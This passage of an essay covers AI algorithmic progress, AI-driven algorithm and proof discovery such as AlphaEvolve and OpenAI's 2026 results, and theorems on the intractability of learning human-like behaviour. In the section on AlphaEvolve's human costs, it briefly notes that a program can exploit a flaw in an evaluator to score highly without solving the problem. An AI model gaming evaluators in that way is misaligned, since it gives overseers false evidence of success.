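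Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews the main estimates and gives a best guess of a tenfold improvement a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between two and 50. It also questions whether "algorithmic progress" is the right name. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the method to how economists measure productivity, as the growth left over after accounting for labour and capital. For AI, the remainder includes everything the known inputs don't explain, such as better training data.

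Better training data may account for most of this progress. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) compared the gain from replacing GPT-2's design with OLMo-2's to the gain from replacing older training text with newer text. The older text came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, and the newer text came from a crawl of the whole web, filtered by a program trained to predict which pages help a model learn. Better data contributed more than better design between 2019 and 2025, though Patel and Han call it naive to conclude that work on the models mattered much less.

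No hardness assumption ruled out any of these gains. Finding the best weights for a neural network is NP-hard in general, but training only has to find good ones, and a benchmark score guarantees nothing about other inputs.

### Constant factors and exponents in AI

Improvements in AI training can also lower either a constant factor or an exponent. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to reconstruct the 22,000-fold gain from its parts. They trained small language models, changed one component at a time, and measured how much computation each version needed to reach the same quality. Most changes reduced the computation by less than a factor of two. All of them together, including the switch to the Transformer, the network design behind current language models, reduced it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate reductions gives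 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap.

The size of the models explains much of the missing gain. Most of the changes saved about the same factor at every size, but the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM, an older design that reads text one word at a time, grew with the amount of computation, from 7.9-fold at a modest level of quality to 29-fold at a higher one. If a new method needs C^0.9 operations where an old one needs C, it saves a factor of C^0.1, which is about 40 when C is 10¹⁶ and about 160 when C is 10²².

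Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to the scale of 2023 and estimated a total gain of about 3,360-fold. The switch from LSTMs to early Transformers accounts for a factor of 352, a better balance between model size and the amount of training text for 3.7, and everything else for only 2.6. At 10¹⁶ operations, the total gain is perhaps 20-fold, less than they attribute to a decade of better hardware.

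The measured rate then depends on the comparison. Suppose a company trains ever larger models with the same design, a Transformer that uses only part of its network for each word. Its algorithms appear to improve by 63 per cent a year when measured against an LSTM, but not at all against an ordinary Transformer. A high measured rate of algorithmic progress can therefore come from a discovery made years earlier and a growing budget.

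The extrapolation is the weak point. The largest Transformers in these experiments had 29 million adjustable weights, and Epoch AI objects that the method extrapolates the results across five orders of magnitude of computation. Gundlach and colleagues also acknowledge that few people have studied how best to scale up LSTMs, so better settings might shrink the gap.

### Gains after pretraining

Several of these estimates cover only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, but much of the recent improvement came from later stages of training. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, says in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in capabilities in recent years. Kaplan adds that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including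 some that advanced the state of the art.

Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives Kaplan's comparison of this loss with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks:

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
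| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Between GPT-4o and o3, the score rose by 22 points while the loss barely changed. GPT-4.5 was the best at predicting text but scored lower than o1 and o3. The main difference is reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model practises tasks such as mathematics and programming and is rewarded for success. Studies of pretraining alone can miss gains of this size, though some of the 22 points may come from the computation used in reinforcement learning rather than from better algorithms.

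Anthropic's experience may not be typical. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish believes the company trains its models more efficiently than its competitors do, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. Kaplan still regards computation as "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

### Are improvements getting harder to find?

The textbook record suggests that improvements to algorithms have become rarer. In the 1970s, researchers improved 34 per cent of the algorithm families known at the time, and the share fell in later decades. Sherry and Thompson suggest that some algorithms may have become optimal, that researchers may have already made the easy discoveries, or that attention may have shifted to approximate methods. The number of computer scientists grew over the same period, so the yield per researcher must have fallen faster than the share.

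Hardware could be another cause. *Why does hardware grow like algorithms*, a post on Robin Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, considers the possibility that there are always plenty of decent ideas and that faster computers let people test more of them. This would explain why algorithms and hardware often improve at similar rates. It does not explain the slowdown in the textbook record, which began while processors were still getting faster every year.

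A long run of shrinking gains does not prove that little improvement remains, though. Between 1990 and August 2026, the best exponent for matrix multiplication fell by less than 0.005, so anyone extrapolating that trend would have expected almost no further improvement. Two months later OpenAI lowered it by another 0.12, and only the lower bound that followed in November showed that it could go no lower.

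Steady exponential progress can also hide diminishing returns, because the effort behind it may be growing exponentially too. Economists describe this with a number r, defined so that each doubling of cumulative research effort multiplies efficiency by 2ʳ. If r is 1, efficiency can double every year only if cumulative effort also doubles every year. If r is 0.5, the effort has to quadruple every year. Epoch AI reports that estimates of r for AI range from below 1 to above 1 and are very uncertain. They would be higher if progress has been faster than earlier studies assumed, and lower if part of the progress is credited to larger training runs.

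If Gundlach and colleagues are right, a limit on computation would slow algorithmic progress as well, since the computation behind notable models had been growing about fourfold a year. Such a limit would also make good ideas harder to recognise, because some of the best ones look unimpressive in small experiments. Epoch AI notes, against this view, that capabilities had recently improved without much growth in training computation. It thinks better data is the more likely explanation.

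The newest evidence does not show a slowdown. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's progress since October 2025 had been about twice as fast as in the previous 18 months, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR saw no strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, although Anthropic removed the analysis of possible bottlenecks from the published version. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI systems doing research. Because research effort rose along with the results, the doubled rate cannot be used to determine whether each improvement took more work than the last.

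## What happens when AI systems search for algorithms

When an AI system searches for an algorithm, its operators can count the attempts and measure the computing time. These searches therefore show how much effort a discovery takes more directly than long-run trends do, because in those trends effort and results grew together. The early systems improved a program step by step, guided by an automatic score. Since 2026, general-purpose models have also produced whole proofs, some of which establish faster algorithms for famous problems. The companies behind these searches have published many successes, some of the costs and few of the failures.

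### Propose, score, repeat

In 2022 Google DeepMind built AlphaTensor, a system that searched for faster ways to multiply small matrices. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices using 47 multiplications, two fewer than Strassen's method. The new method works only in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, so it applies to single bits but not to ordinary numbers.

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) is a more general successor that can work on any problem whose solutions a program can score. The user writes a description of the problem, a simple starting program, and an evaluator program that tests and scores candidates. AlphaEvolve then puts some of the best programs so far into a prompt for a language model, which proposes changes to the code. A fast version of Google's Gemini model supplies many ideas, and a more powerful version supplies fewer but better ones. AlphaEvolve runs and scores the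 changed programs, then adds the best to the database it uses to build the next prompt.

If the database held only the highest-scoring programs, the search could get stuck on variations of a single idea. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), AlphaEvolve also keeps programs that differ in length or complexity, or lets separate groups of programs develop side by side.

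Scoring every intermediate version greatly reduces the number of tries a search needs. Suppose a good program is 15 changes away from the starting program, and the model proposes the right next change once in 1,000 tries. If each change raises the score, the search can keep each one as it is found, and it needs about 15,000 tries on average. If the score rose only once all 15 changes were in place, the search would need about 10⁴⁵ tries. The 1-in-1,000 rate is invented, but AlphaEvolve's best-known result did take 15 successive changes.

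### One multiplication fewer

That result is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. AlphaEvolve found it indirectly, by improving a program that starts from random numbers and adjusts them until they form a correct multiplication method. The 15 changes affected such things as the starting values and how the program measured its errors.

A proposed method is easy to check. The two input matrices and their product each have 16 entries, so there are 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 coefficients to compare, each a sum of 48 terms. A computer can do this in about a millisecond.

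The new method extends to larger matrices in the same way as Strassen's. Each time the matrices become four times as wide, the number of multiplications grows by a factor of 48, which gives an exponent of log₄ 48, or about 2.7925. For matrices with 1,024 rows, the 4 × 4 step repeats five times:

| Method | Multiplications for 4 × 4 | Exponent | Multiplications for 1,024 × 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
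| Schoolbook | 64 | 3 | 1,074 million |
| Strassen, applied twice | 49 | 2.8074 | 282 million |
| AlphaEvolve | 48 | 2.7925 | 255 million |
| AlphaTensor, only where 1 + 1 = 0 | 47 | 2.7773 | 229 million |

AlphaEvolve's method uses about 10 per cent fewer multiplications than Strassen's at this size, but it needs more additions. *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (Dumas, Pernet and colleagues, 2026) starts from a later 48-multiplication method that also works for ordinary numbers. The first version of that method needed 315 additions, subtractions and scalings per 4 × 4 step. Ignoring lower-order terms, it takes about 10.84·n^2.7925 operations in total, while a good version of Strassen's method takes 5.73·n^2.8074. On those figures, the new method would need fewer operations only for matrices with more than 4 × 10¹⁸ rows.

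Dumas and colleagues reduced the 315 operations to 204, which lowers the crossing point to about 24 million rows. If both methods first convert the matrices to a more convenient form, the crossing point falls to roughly 4,500 rows, though the conversion also takes time. Finding the shortest sequence of additions is NP-hard, so they used heuristics, including random walks.

### Savings in working systems

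AlphaEvolve has had more practical effect on software that people already run. Google DeepMind reported gains inside Google in 2025, and Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) added results from its customers:

| Task | Reported gain |
|---|---|
| Scheduling jobs in Google's data centres | 0.7 per cent of worldwide computing capacity recovered |
| A matrix multiplication routine used to train Gemini | 23 per cent faster |
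| FlashAttention, a routine used in Transformers | Up to 32.5 per cent faster |
| Google's Spanner database | 20 per cent less redundant writing to storage |
| Routes for the logistics company FM Logistic | 10.4 per cent more efficient |
| Training a large model at the payments company Klarna | Twice as fast |
| Molecular models at the software company Schrödinger | About four times as fast |

These are all improvements in constant factors or heuristics. Even in route planning, which is NP-hard, FM Logistic's heavily optimised routes could still be improved by 10 per cent.

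Google sells access to AlphaEvolve and chose which results to publish, so the table is poor evidence of how often a search fails. A trial on more than 50 open problems in mathematics is more informative. AlphaEvolve matched the best known solution in about 75 per cent of cases and improved on it in 20 per cent, which leaves about 5 per cent where it did worse.

Searching for algorithms with AI can take a lot of human work as well as computing time. Google DeepMind could set up most of the mathematical experiments within hours, but the experts in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) spent many months finding the constraints and scoring rules that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. A program that exploits a flaw in the evaluator gets a high score without solving the problem, so writing a good evaluator can be a large part of the discovery.

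Other developers have built similar systems. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source system that runs on models anyone can download. It matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks. Researchers have also used AlphaEvolve to study the limits of algorithms. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) mentions new proofs, made with AlphaEvolve's help, that some problems are hard even to approximate, including the travelling salesman problem with realistic distances.

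### Four thousand problems

Lipton (2023), in *Things We Did Not Know How to Compute*, asked when a large AI system would develop a conceptually new algorithm for something people previously could not compute, or could not compute as well. He ruled out code-rewriting tricks and better starting cases for a recursion. The 48-multiplication method is a better starting case, so it would not have counted. The results of October 2026 included algorithms that meet his criteria.

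On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts generated by an unreleased model. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. According to Zvi, OpenAI told the model in the prompt to resolve the problem and present a full solution even if the problem was "open". The manuscripts are grouped into 372 families, each made up of a main result with its consequences and alternative proofs. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that most results followed one fixed procedure and took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing each. The exceptions included the new result on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function.

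Dividing 372 by 4,000 gives a success rate of about 9 per cent. This figure is rough because some families contain partial progress, and problems and families don't necessarily match one to one. The model may also have solved other problems, since *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* (International Business Times) reports that OpenAI published only the results it considered significant.

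The three-hour average covers only successful attempts. If every attempt had taken three hours, the whole experiment would have taken 12,000 hours, or about 32 for each family. That is still very little for problems that specialists had left open for years, though it doesn't include training the model.

The two most prominent algorithms in the release, for multiplying matrices and whole numbers, are impractical. The experiment therefore suggests that finding a better exponent can require few resources, but it provides no evidence about the resources needed to find a faster program.

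### Two refutations on one day

The refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis came from the same kind of model. According to the companies' accounts in Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi*, OpenAI's model produced its refutation on 16 October 2026, and the Lean check was complete the next day. Anthropic says an internal Claude research model found the core algorithm without human input, also on 16 October. The papers list their authors as "OpenAI" and "Claude (Anthropic)".

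People did more work on explaining the proof than on discovering it. According to Interia, three scientists spent ten days making OpenAI's proof easier to read before its release on 26 October. Impagliazzo called it a complete shock that both discoveries happened on the same day.

Two companies found such an algorithm within 24 hours of each other, which would be unlikely if finding it had required exceptional luck. More probably, the best models had just become able to find it. The two searches were not fully independent, though, since both models had presumably been trained on much of the same published research.

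Press accounts of the discoveries give no figure for the computing time. OpenAI's other results do not help much in estimating it, because they used such different amounts of computing. The October results took a few hours each, while Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that OpenAI spent millions of dollars' worth of computing power on the Millennium Prize problems.

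### Why the searches succeeded

All these searches had a fast and reliable way to recognise success. AlphaEvolve has its evaluator, and Lean can check a proof of any length. According to Tamindir, Szeider pointed out that people still have to confirm that the statement proved in Lean is the one claimed in the paper. Levin's universal search also depends on having such a test. Tasks with slow or ambiguous tests, such as designing a drug or software that people will like, don't offer this advantage.

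Machines can also try approaches that people consider a waste of time. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had made 80 years earlier about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Most mathematicians believed the conjecture and had tried to prove it. OpenAI's *model disproves discrete geometry conjecture* describes the system as a general-purpose reasoning model. Marcus's *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest headlines* quotes the mathematician Thomas Bloom, who credited the model's success to "superhuman levels of patience" and broad technical knowledge.

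Melanie Matchett Wood, a mathematician at Harvard, said in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* that the experts who examined the proof would have found a counterexample if they had spent the same time looking for one. Andrew Sutherland of MIT made a similar point to Scientific American about another proof, saying that people avoid a problem once it has a reputation for being hard. The prompt for that proof included an instruction to divide the work among as many as 64 agents.

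Many of the solutions combine existing techniques from different fields. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's math breakthrough played to AI's strengths* found no genuinely new technique in the unit-distance proof, and Claude's 3SUM algorithm adapted a matrix method from 1982. In August 2026, OpenAI's model Astra solved a problem about quantum games. Henry Yuen had worked on the problem for a couple of years in graduate school and partly solved it in 2016. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen (2026) writes that the proof begins where his 2016 paper stopped and continues with tricks that specialists in other areas probably knew.

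This fits universal search, where the slowdown is roughly one divided by the share of time the successful program receives. A model trained on most of mathematics spends a far larger share of its time on combinations of known ideas than a random search would. If the missing step in a proof is one of 10,000 known techniques and the model can check each one in a minute, checking them all takes at most a week. A step that resembles nothing in the literature gets a much smaller share of the time.

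Not everything in these results came from known pieces, however. Aaronson credits the AI with discovering the new code in the Unique Games proof, and the matrix multiplication result had to go beyond the laser method. It is hard to say how much originality this took, because even a new construction is made of older parts when examined in enough detail.

### Missing failures and missing costs

It is hard to judge an AI system's success rate unless its failures are published too. When OpenAI announced ten mathematical results in August, it said the tokens needed to find them would have cost about $2,000 at the public price of its GPT-5.6 Sol model (quoted in thezvi, *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*). Willison (2026) read this as a limit of $2,000 for each result, and noted that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had spent that much on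 without success. The cost per result could therefore be $200, $2,000 or, if failures are included, much more.

The October release was better in this respect because OpenAI disclosed the number of problems. But it did not publish the computing time for each problem or the prompt, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. Sutherland argued that outsiders should treat the single-prompt claims as unverified until they can use the model. Those claims affect any estimate of the resources used to find the proofs, but not whether the proofs are correct.

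How OpenAI chose the 4,000 problems also affects what the success rate means. SMARTmania's *Umělá inteligence prý vyvrátila klíčovou hypotézu z roku 1999* reports that an independent panel of mathematicians has asked AI companies to publish how they choose problems. A list of famous conjectures would be harder than a random sample of open problems, but it would also contain questions that many people had already reduced to one missing step.

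Epoch AI tests new flagship models on a fixed list of open problems (*About FrontierMath*, 2026). Each model gets four runs per problem, with up to a million tokens of output per run, and Epoch AI records passing solutions on each problem's page. Anyone can therefore count the problems that remain unsolved at a known level of effort.

Even a recorded failure shows only that one search did not succeed. The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, posed in 2009, would rule out one broad class of quantum speed-ups. Aaronson assumed that OpenAI had tried it and was surprised not to find it in the October release. About a month later, the startup Physical Superintelligence announced a proof, with a Lean certificate, obtained by running its own research software on an internal Claude model. Aaronson does not know how much the software contributed. The problem may have been harder than those OpenAI solved,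 or OpenAI's model may have missed a proof that another system could find.

Successes also need to be compared with what earlier models can do. The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?* points out that the unit-distance result does not show that the newer model was better, because a mathematician got the publicly available ChatGPT 5.5 Pro to reproduce it. OpenAI may have succeeded mainly by trying many problems. By contrast, when Yuen tried GPT 5.5 on the quantum problem a month before Astra's proof, it made little progress. His attempt was informal, though, and may have used much less computation.

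Almost all the famous algorithms from these searches are asymptotic results. OpenAI expects that finding practical algorithms for the problems affected by the refuted hypothesis "will require significant further research", according to The Tribune's *AI models have produced proofs challenging major theories in maths, computing, physics*.

Heuristics for optimisation problems are closer to practical use. The Decoder's *An OpenAI AI model finished second in the AtCoder Heuristics World Finals* describes a ten-hour contest in July 2025 to write the best heuristics for a difficult optimisation problem. OpenAI's model worked without help and led for much of the contest, but a human competitor overtook it near the end.

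### Do better algorithms speed up the search?

An AI system that finds faster algorithms could use them to train a better successor or to run more searches. AlphaEvolve uses Gemini to propose changes, and its 23 per cent speed-up of one routine shortened Gemini's training by 1 per cent.

The overall saving is small because the routine took only about a twentieth of the training time. Even if AlphaEvolve had made the routine infinitely fast, training would have been only about 5 per cent shorter. Large gains require improvements to many parts of the process. Halving the training time would take 69 successive savings of 1 per cent.

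If a search takes a year and produces a 1 per cent saving in computation, and computation is the only bottleneck, the next search of the same size will finish less than four days sooner. Rising difficulty could easily cancel out this gain unless later improvements are much larger or far more frequent. The 0.7 per cent of computing capacity that Google recovered in its data centres is a gain of similar size.

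Savings in researchers' time are larger. Google DeepMind reports that AlphaEvolve cut the time needed to optimise such routines from weeks of expert work to days of automated experiments. In two days, it also found better rules for what to keep in a computer's fast memory, a task that had previously taken people months. If researchers' time limits progress, these savings matter more than the 1 per cent. But they apply only to tasks the system can take over, and people still have to choose the tasks and write the evaluators.

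METR estimated that Anthropic's progress roughly doubled in speed, mostly because AI systems were doing research. That estimate covers a much wider research loop, including writing code, running experiments and choosing what to try, and METR inferred it from overall progress instead of measuring the effect of one algorithm. The two figures are compatible because a model that does more of the research can speed up discovery a great deal even if each algorithm it finds makes the next training run only slightly cheaper.

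The theoretical breakthroughs have so far added nothing to the loop. Matrix multiplication takes up most of the computation in AI, so a practical algorithm with an exponent near 9/4 could make a large difference to training. But Zvi's review of the October release found no case in which the new algorithm runs faster in practice.

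## Proofs that learning human-like intelligence is intractable

Developers trained the models behind these discoveries by adjusting the weights of a large neural network until its outputs fitted example data. Finding good weights is a computational problem, and theorists have known since 1988 that one version of it is NP-complete. In 2024 a group of cognitive scientists and computer scientists published a theorem that they interpret as showing that it is practically impossible to create human-like AI by learning from human behaviour. The theorem appears to be sound, but it concerns a much broader problem than learning from human behaviour.

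### A network with three nodes

Blum and Rivest (1988), in *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete*, studied a network with n inputs (each 0 or 1), two hidden nodes and one output node. Each hidden node computes a weighted sum of the inputs and switches on if the sum is above a threshold. The output node applies the same rule to the hidden nodes' outputs and answers plus or minus. Given a list of examples with the required answers, the problem is to decide whether any weights and thresholds make the network answer every example correctly.

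The proof starts from a puzzle already known to be NP-complete, which is to divide people into two teams so that no committee is entirely on one team. For example, the people might be Ann, Ben and Cara, and the committees Ann with Ben and Ben with Cara. The reduction turns each person into an example with the answer minus and each committee into an example with the answer plus. An input of all zeros also gets a plus. Putting Ann and Cara on one team and Ben on the other solves the puzzle and also gives working weights, which are −1, 3, −1 for the first hidden node and 3, −1, 3 for the second.

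| Input (Ann, Ben, Cara) | Required answer | Total at node 1 | Total at node 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | plus | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 0 | minus | −1 | 3 |
| 0, 1, 0 | minus | 3 | −1 |
| 0, 0, 1 | minus | −1 | 3 |
| 1, 1, 0 | plus | 2 | 2 |
| 0, 1, 1 | plus | 2 | 2 |

A node is on when its total is above −½, and the network answers plus only when both nodes are on.

The translation also works in the other direction. Both nodes must be on for the all-zero input, so their thresholds are below zero. If one node switched off for every member of a committee separately, each member's weight would be no higher than that negative threshold. The sum of those weights would be lower still, so the node would also switch off for the committee's example, which needs a plus. Working weights therefore never put a whole committee on one team. Blum and Rivest added six more examples to exclude other ways of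 combining the two hidden nodes.

Companies can still train networks with billions of weights, partly because these networks have spare capacity. A network with one hidden node for every plus example can fit any list of examples without contradictions, because each node can recognise exactly one input. In a subtler case from Blum and Rivest, the output node answers plus when exactly one hidden node is on. Training this network is NP-complete if inputs can take three values. But a single node can fit the same examples if it also receives the products of all pairs of inputs, and linear programming finds its weights in polynomial time. With 100 original inputs, that node receives about 5,000 inputs in total.

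Extra nodes don't always make training easier. It stays NP-complete for some networks with n² hidden nodes, though the hard cases must have more examples than hidden nodes, since otherwise the network could memorise them. Allowing some errors doesn't make the worst case easy either. Stephen Judd had already shown in 1987 that deciding whether a network can get even two-thirds of its examples right is NP-complete. The networks in his proof had irregular connections, and the examples encoded logic puzzles. Training on photographs or sentences probably works mainly because such data are nothing like those encoded puzzles.

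Later work suggests that training neural networks is even harder in the worst case. *Training Neural Networks is ER-complete* (Abrahamsen et al.) proved that finding weights with a total error below a given limit is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. That problem is probably not in NP.

### Learning to read a code

Learning requires predicting correctly on new inputs as well as fitting examples. A network that only memorises its examples fits them perfectly but can't make these predictions. Kearns and Valiant, in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata*, proved that prediction can be intractable too, however the learner represents what it has learned. Using a larger or differently shaped network therefore doesn't avoid the problem.

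Their argument turns public-key codes into learning problems. Anyone who has the public key can produce as many examples as they like by encrypting numbers and labelling each result by whether the original was even or odd. With the small product 8,633 from earlier and an RSA exponent of 5, the number 2 becomes 32, and 7 becomes 8,174, the remainder when 16,807 is divided by 8,633. The learner is given 32 labelled "even" and 8,174 labelled "odd", and has to predict the label for a new encrypted number. At realistic key sizes, doing this even slightly better than chance would break the code. Yet the rule is simple in the sense that a small circuit containing the private key can apply it. If the code is secure, there are simple rules that no efficient learner can learn from examples.

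Kearns and Valiant needed cryptographic assumptions. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (2025) derives a related limit from NP-hardness, for learners that have few examples. If NP problems have no fast randomised algorithms of a certain kind, there is a family of rules for which the minimum number of examples containing enough information is small, but no polynomial-time learner can succeed with a number that depends only on that minimum. If NP problems do have such algorithms, a polynomial-time learner needs only about the minimum number of examples for every family of the type considered.

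People are subject to these limits as well. Nobody learns to read RSA messages by looking at examples of them.

### The AI-by-Learning theorem

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues apply this kind of reasoning to human-like intelligence. They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has perfect data on how people behave and may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. They call the engineer's task AI-by-Learning.

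A situation s is a string of n bits, and a behaviour is a string of m bits. For each situation, some set Bₛ of the possible behaviours B counts as human-like. Dr Ingenia can draw as many examples as there is time for from a distribution D of situations and behaviours. The task is to find a program A, at most K bits long, for which

Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n)

The left side is the probability that the program does something human-like in a situation drawn from D. The fraction on the right is the probability that a random behaviour would be human-like, and ε(n) is the required improvement over that. This improvement can be tiny, as long as it doesn't shrink faster than some fixed power of 1/n. For example, if 4 of 256 behaviours are human-like, chance is 1.5625 per cent, and with n = 1,000 and an improvement of 1/n², the program needs 1.5626 per cent. Dr Ingenia only needs to succeed with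 a small probability, δ(n), which has the same kind of lower limit.

The theorem is that AI-by-Learning is intractable even under these conditions. The proof uses Perfect-vs-Chance, a version of the two-case problem that Hirahara proved NP-hard in the work on partial MCSP. In this version, each example has the answer 0 or 1, and either an efficient program of at most k bits predicts every answer or no program of that length does more than negligibly better than a coin toss.

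Suppose a fast method for AI-by-Learning exists. We could then use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance by giving it the examples, with the questions as situations and the answers as human behaviour. We would test the resulting program on fresh examples, repeat this many times and keep the best program. If a perfect program exists, the method must sometimes find one that beats chance. Even if each run has only a 1 per cent chance of success, the chance that 500 runs all fail is less than 1 per cent. If no program beats chance, the tests will almost certainly show that. The method would therefore give a fast randomised algorithm for every NP problem, which would put us in Impagliazzo's Algorithmica.

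Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any system built in the next few decades is "astronomically unlikely" to be anything like a human mind, and that current systems are "decoys". They extend the conclusion to single capacities such as language, reasoning and perception. They argue that building a mind piece by piece would not avoid the problem, because a fast method for making and joining the pieces would be a fast method for making the whole.

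They also predict that AI will be wrong in exponentially many situations, however much it improves. This is less damaging than it sounds, because a program can be wrong in that many situations and still be right in 99 per cent of them. There are about 1.27 × 10³⁰ situations that can be described in 100 bits, and 1 per cent of those is more than 10²⁸.

### Two meanings of D

The theorem makes very few assumptions about the learning system. Neerlandistiek (2024), reporting on a talk about the result, described it as holding "without additional assumptions on the class of models". The problem is with the data distribution, D. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*, points out that D is the distribution of human behaviour in the story about Dr Ingenia, but in the proof it can be any distribution that a computer can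 sample efficiently, including the ones Hirahara constructed to be hard.

A method that learns from human behaviour might fail completely on Hirahara's examples. It then couldn't be used to solve Perfect-vs-Chance, so there would be no contradiction. It would be the same mistake to argue that formulas with at most two variables per clause must be hard because SAT is NP-hard, since there is a polynomial-time algorithm for those formulas.

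Guerzhoy tests the proof by replacing human-like intelligence with image recognition on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would show that learning to classify these photographs is intractable, but neural networks have done it well since 2012. The same problem arises with a simpler task, in which the situations are black-and-white pictures and the behaviours are "mostly light" and "mostly dark". If D can again be anything, the reduction still works and would show that learning this task is intractable, even though it only requires counting pixels.

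The pass mark is also low enough for a trivial program to meet. Van Rooij and colleagues explicitly include language among the human behaviours they consider. Suppose the task is to predict the next word of an English text from a vocabulary of 50,000, and only the word actually written counts. A random guess is right once in 50,000 tries. A program that always answers "the" is right roughly once in 20, about 2,500 times as often. This program is nothing like a human writer, but it passes the test that the theorem is supposed to make intractable. A stricter test might well be intractable, but showing that would take a different proof.

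The argument has these steps:

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| Perfect-vs-Chance is NP-hard | Proved by Hirahara |
| A fast learner for every distribution would solve it | Proved by van Rooij and colleagues |
| No such learner exists | True unless every NP problem has a fast randomised algorithm |
| Learning from human behaviour requires such a learner | Not proved |
| Current AI systems don't beat chance at human behaviour | False for predicting words |

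*Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) describes the result that remains: under standard assumptions, systems like language models cannot learn some functions, even though a computer can efficiently generate examples of them. This result is true and useful, but Kearns and Valiant's work already pointed to much the same conclusion.

### Could the proof be repaired?

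A repair would have to define human behaviour precisely enough to prove theorems about it, and find a way to encode hard problems in that behaviour. A proof of NP-hardness has to translate an enormous number of different formulas into different inputs. If D is the actual distribution of human behaviour, there is only one D for each n, so supplying a missing lemma would not be enough to repair the proof.

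One could look for hard problems in human behaviour, since people with pen and paper can carry out any algorithm they know. Guerzhoy finds this harder than it looks. People write down intermediate steps, which may make an algorithm much easier to learn, and the algorithms they use may already be in the training data as code. Some human behaviour is certainly unpredictable. For example, no system can learn to predict messages encrypted with a secret random key that is never reused. But another person couldn't predict them either, so failing to do so hardly makes a system less human-like.

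A repaired proof would also have to deal with the assumptions built into a learning method. Seeing 1,000 of the 1,024 rows of an arbitrary table of zeros and ones gives a learner no information about the other 24, which could be filled in 16.8 million ways. No method predicts those rows better than any other on average over all possible tables. But a network that looks for the same small patterns everywhere in a picture has a large advantage on photographs, because photographs contain such patterns. Nobody has proved whether a method with equally suitable assumptions exists for human behaviour as a whole.

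Guerzhoy's reply appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that had published the theorem. Van Rooij and Guest have since repeated their conclusion in an article for psychologists, without addressing the objection about D. They also argue, without relying on the theorem, that an AI model that predicts human behaviour may explain nothing about how people think. Radboud University illustrates this with tide tables, which predicted the tides long before anyone could explain them. The argument is a reasonable warning to cognitive scientists, but it doesn't limit what such an AI model can do.

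Even a repaired theorem would limit how well a system can imitate people, not how capable it can become. A system trained by trial and error on mathematics problems is rewarded for correct proofs, whether or not a person would have written them. It could become better at mathematics than any human without behaving much like a human.

### What evolution can and cannot show

Humans exist, so some physical process has produced human-level intelligence at least once. Guerzhoy argues that anyone who believes no physical process can do so efficiently must accept either that P = NP or that an exponentially unlikely event happened on Earth, perhaps one that we notice only because we are its result. Guerzhoy would sooner doubt that P ≠ NP than accept such an unlikely event.

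*Naturalism, tractability and the adaptive toolbox*, an earlier paper on a related problem, argues against the appeal to evolution. It finds that fitting a collection of simple decision rules to an environment is intractable, even when the rules evolve together with the environment. But this is also a worst-case result, and evolution only had to cope with the environments that existed.

Guerzhoy's dilemma also proves less than it seems to. P versus NP concerns how the computation needed to solve a problem grows as its inputs become arbitrarily large, whereas evolution produced one species with brains of a certain size. That single success is compatible with both P = NP and P ≠ NP, however much computation it required. Evolution also took billions of years and worked on a vast number of organisms in parallel. The existence of humans shows that human-level intelligence is physically possible,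 but it is little evidence of how much computation an engineer would need to reproduce it.

### A limit without hardness assumptions

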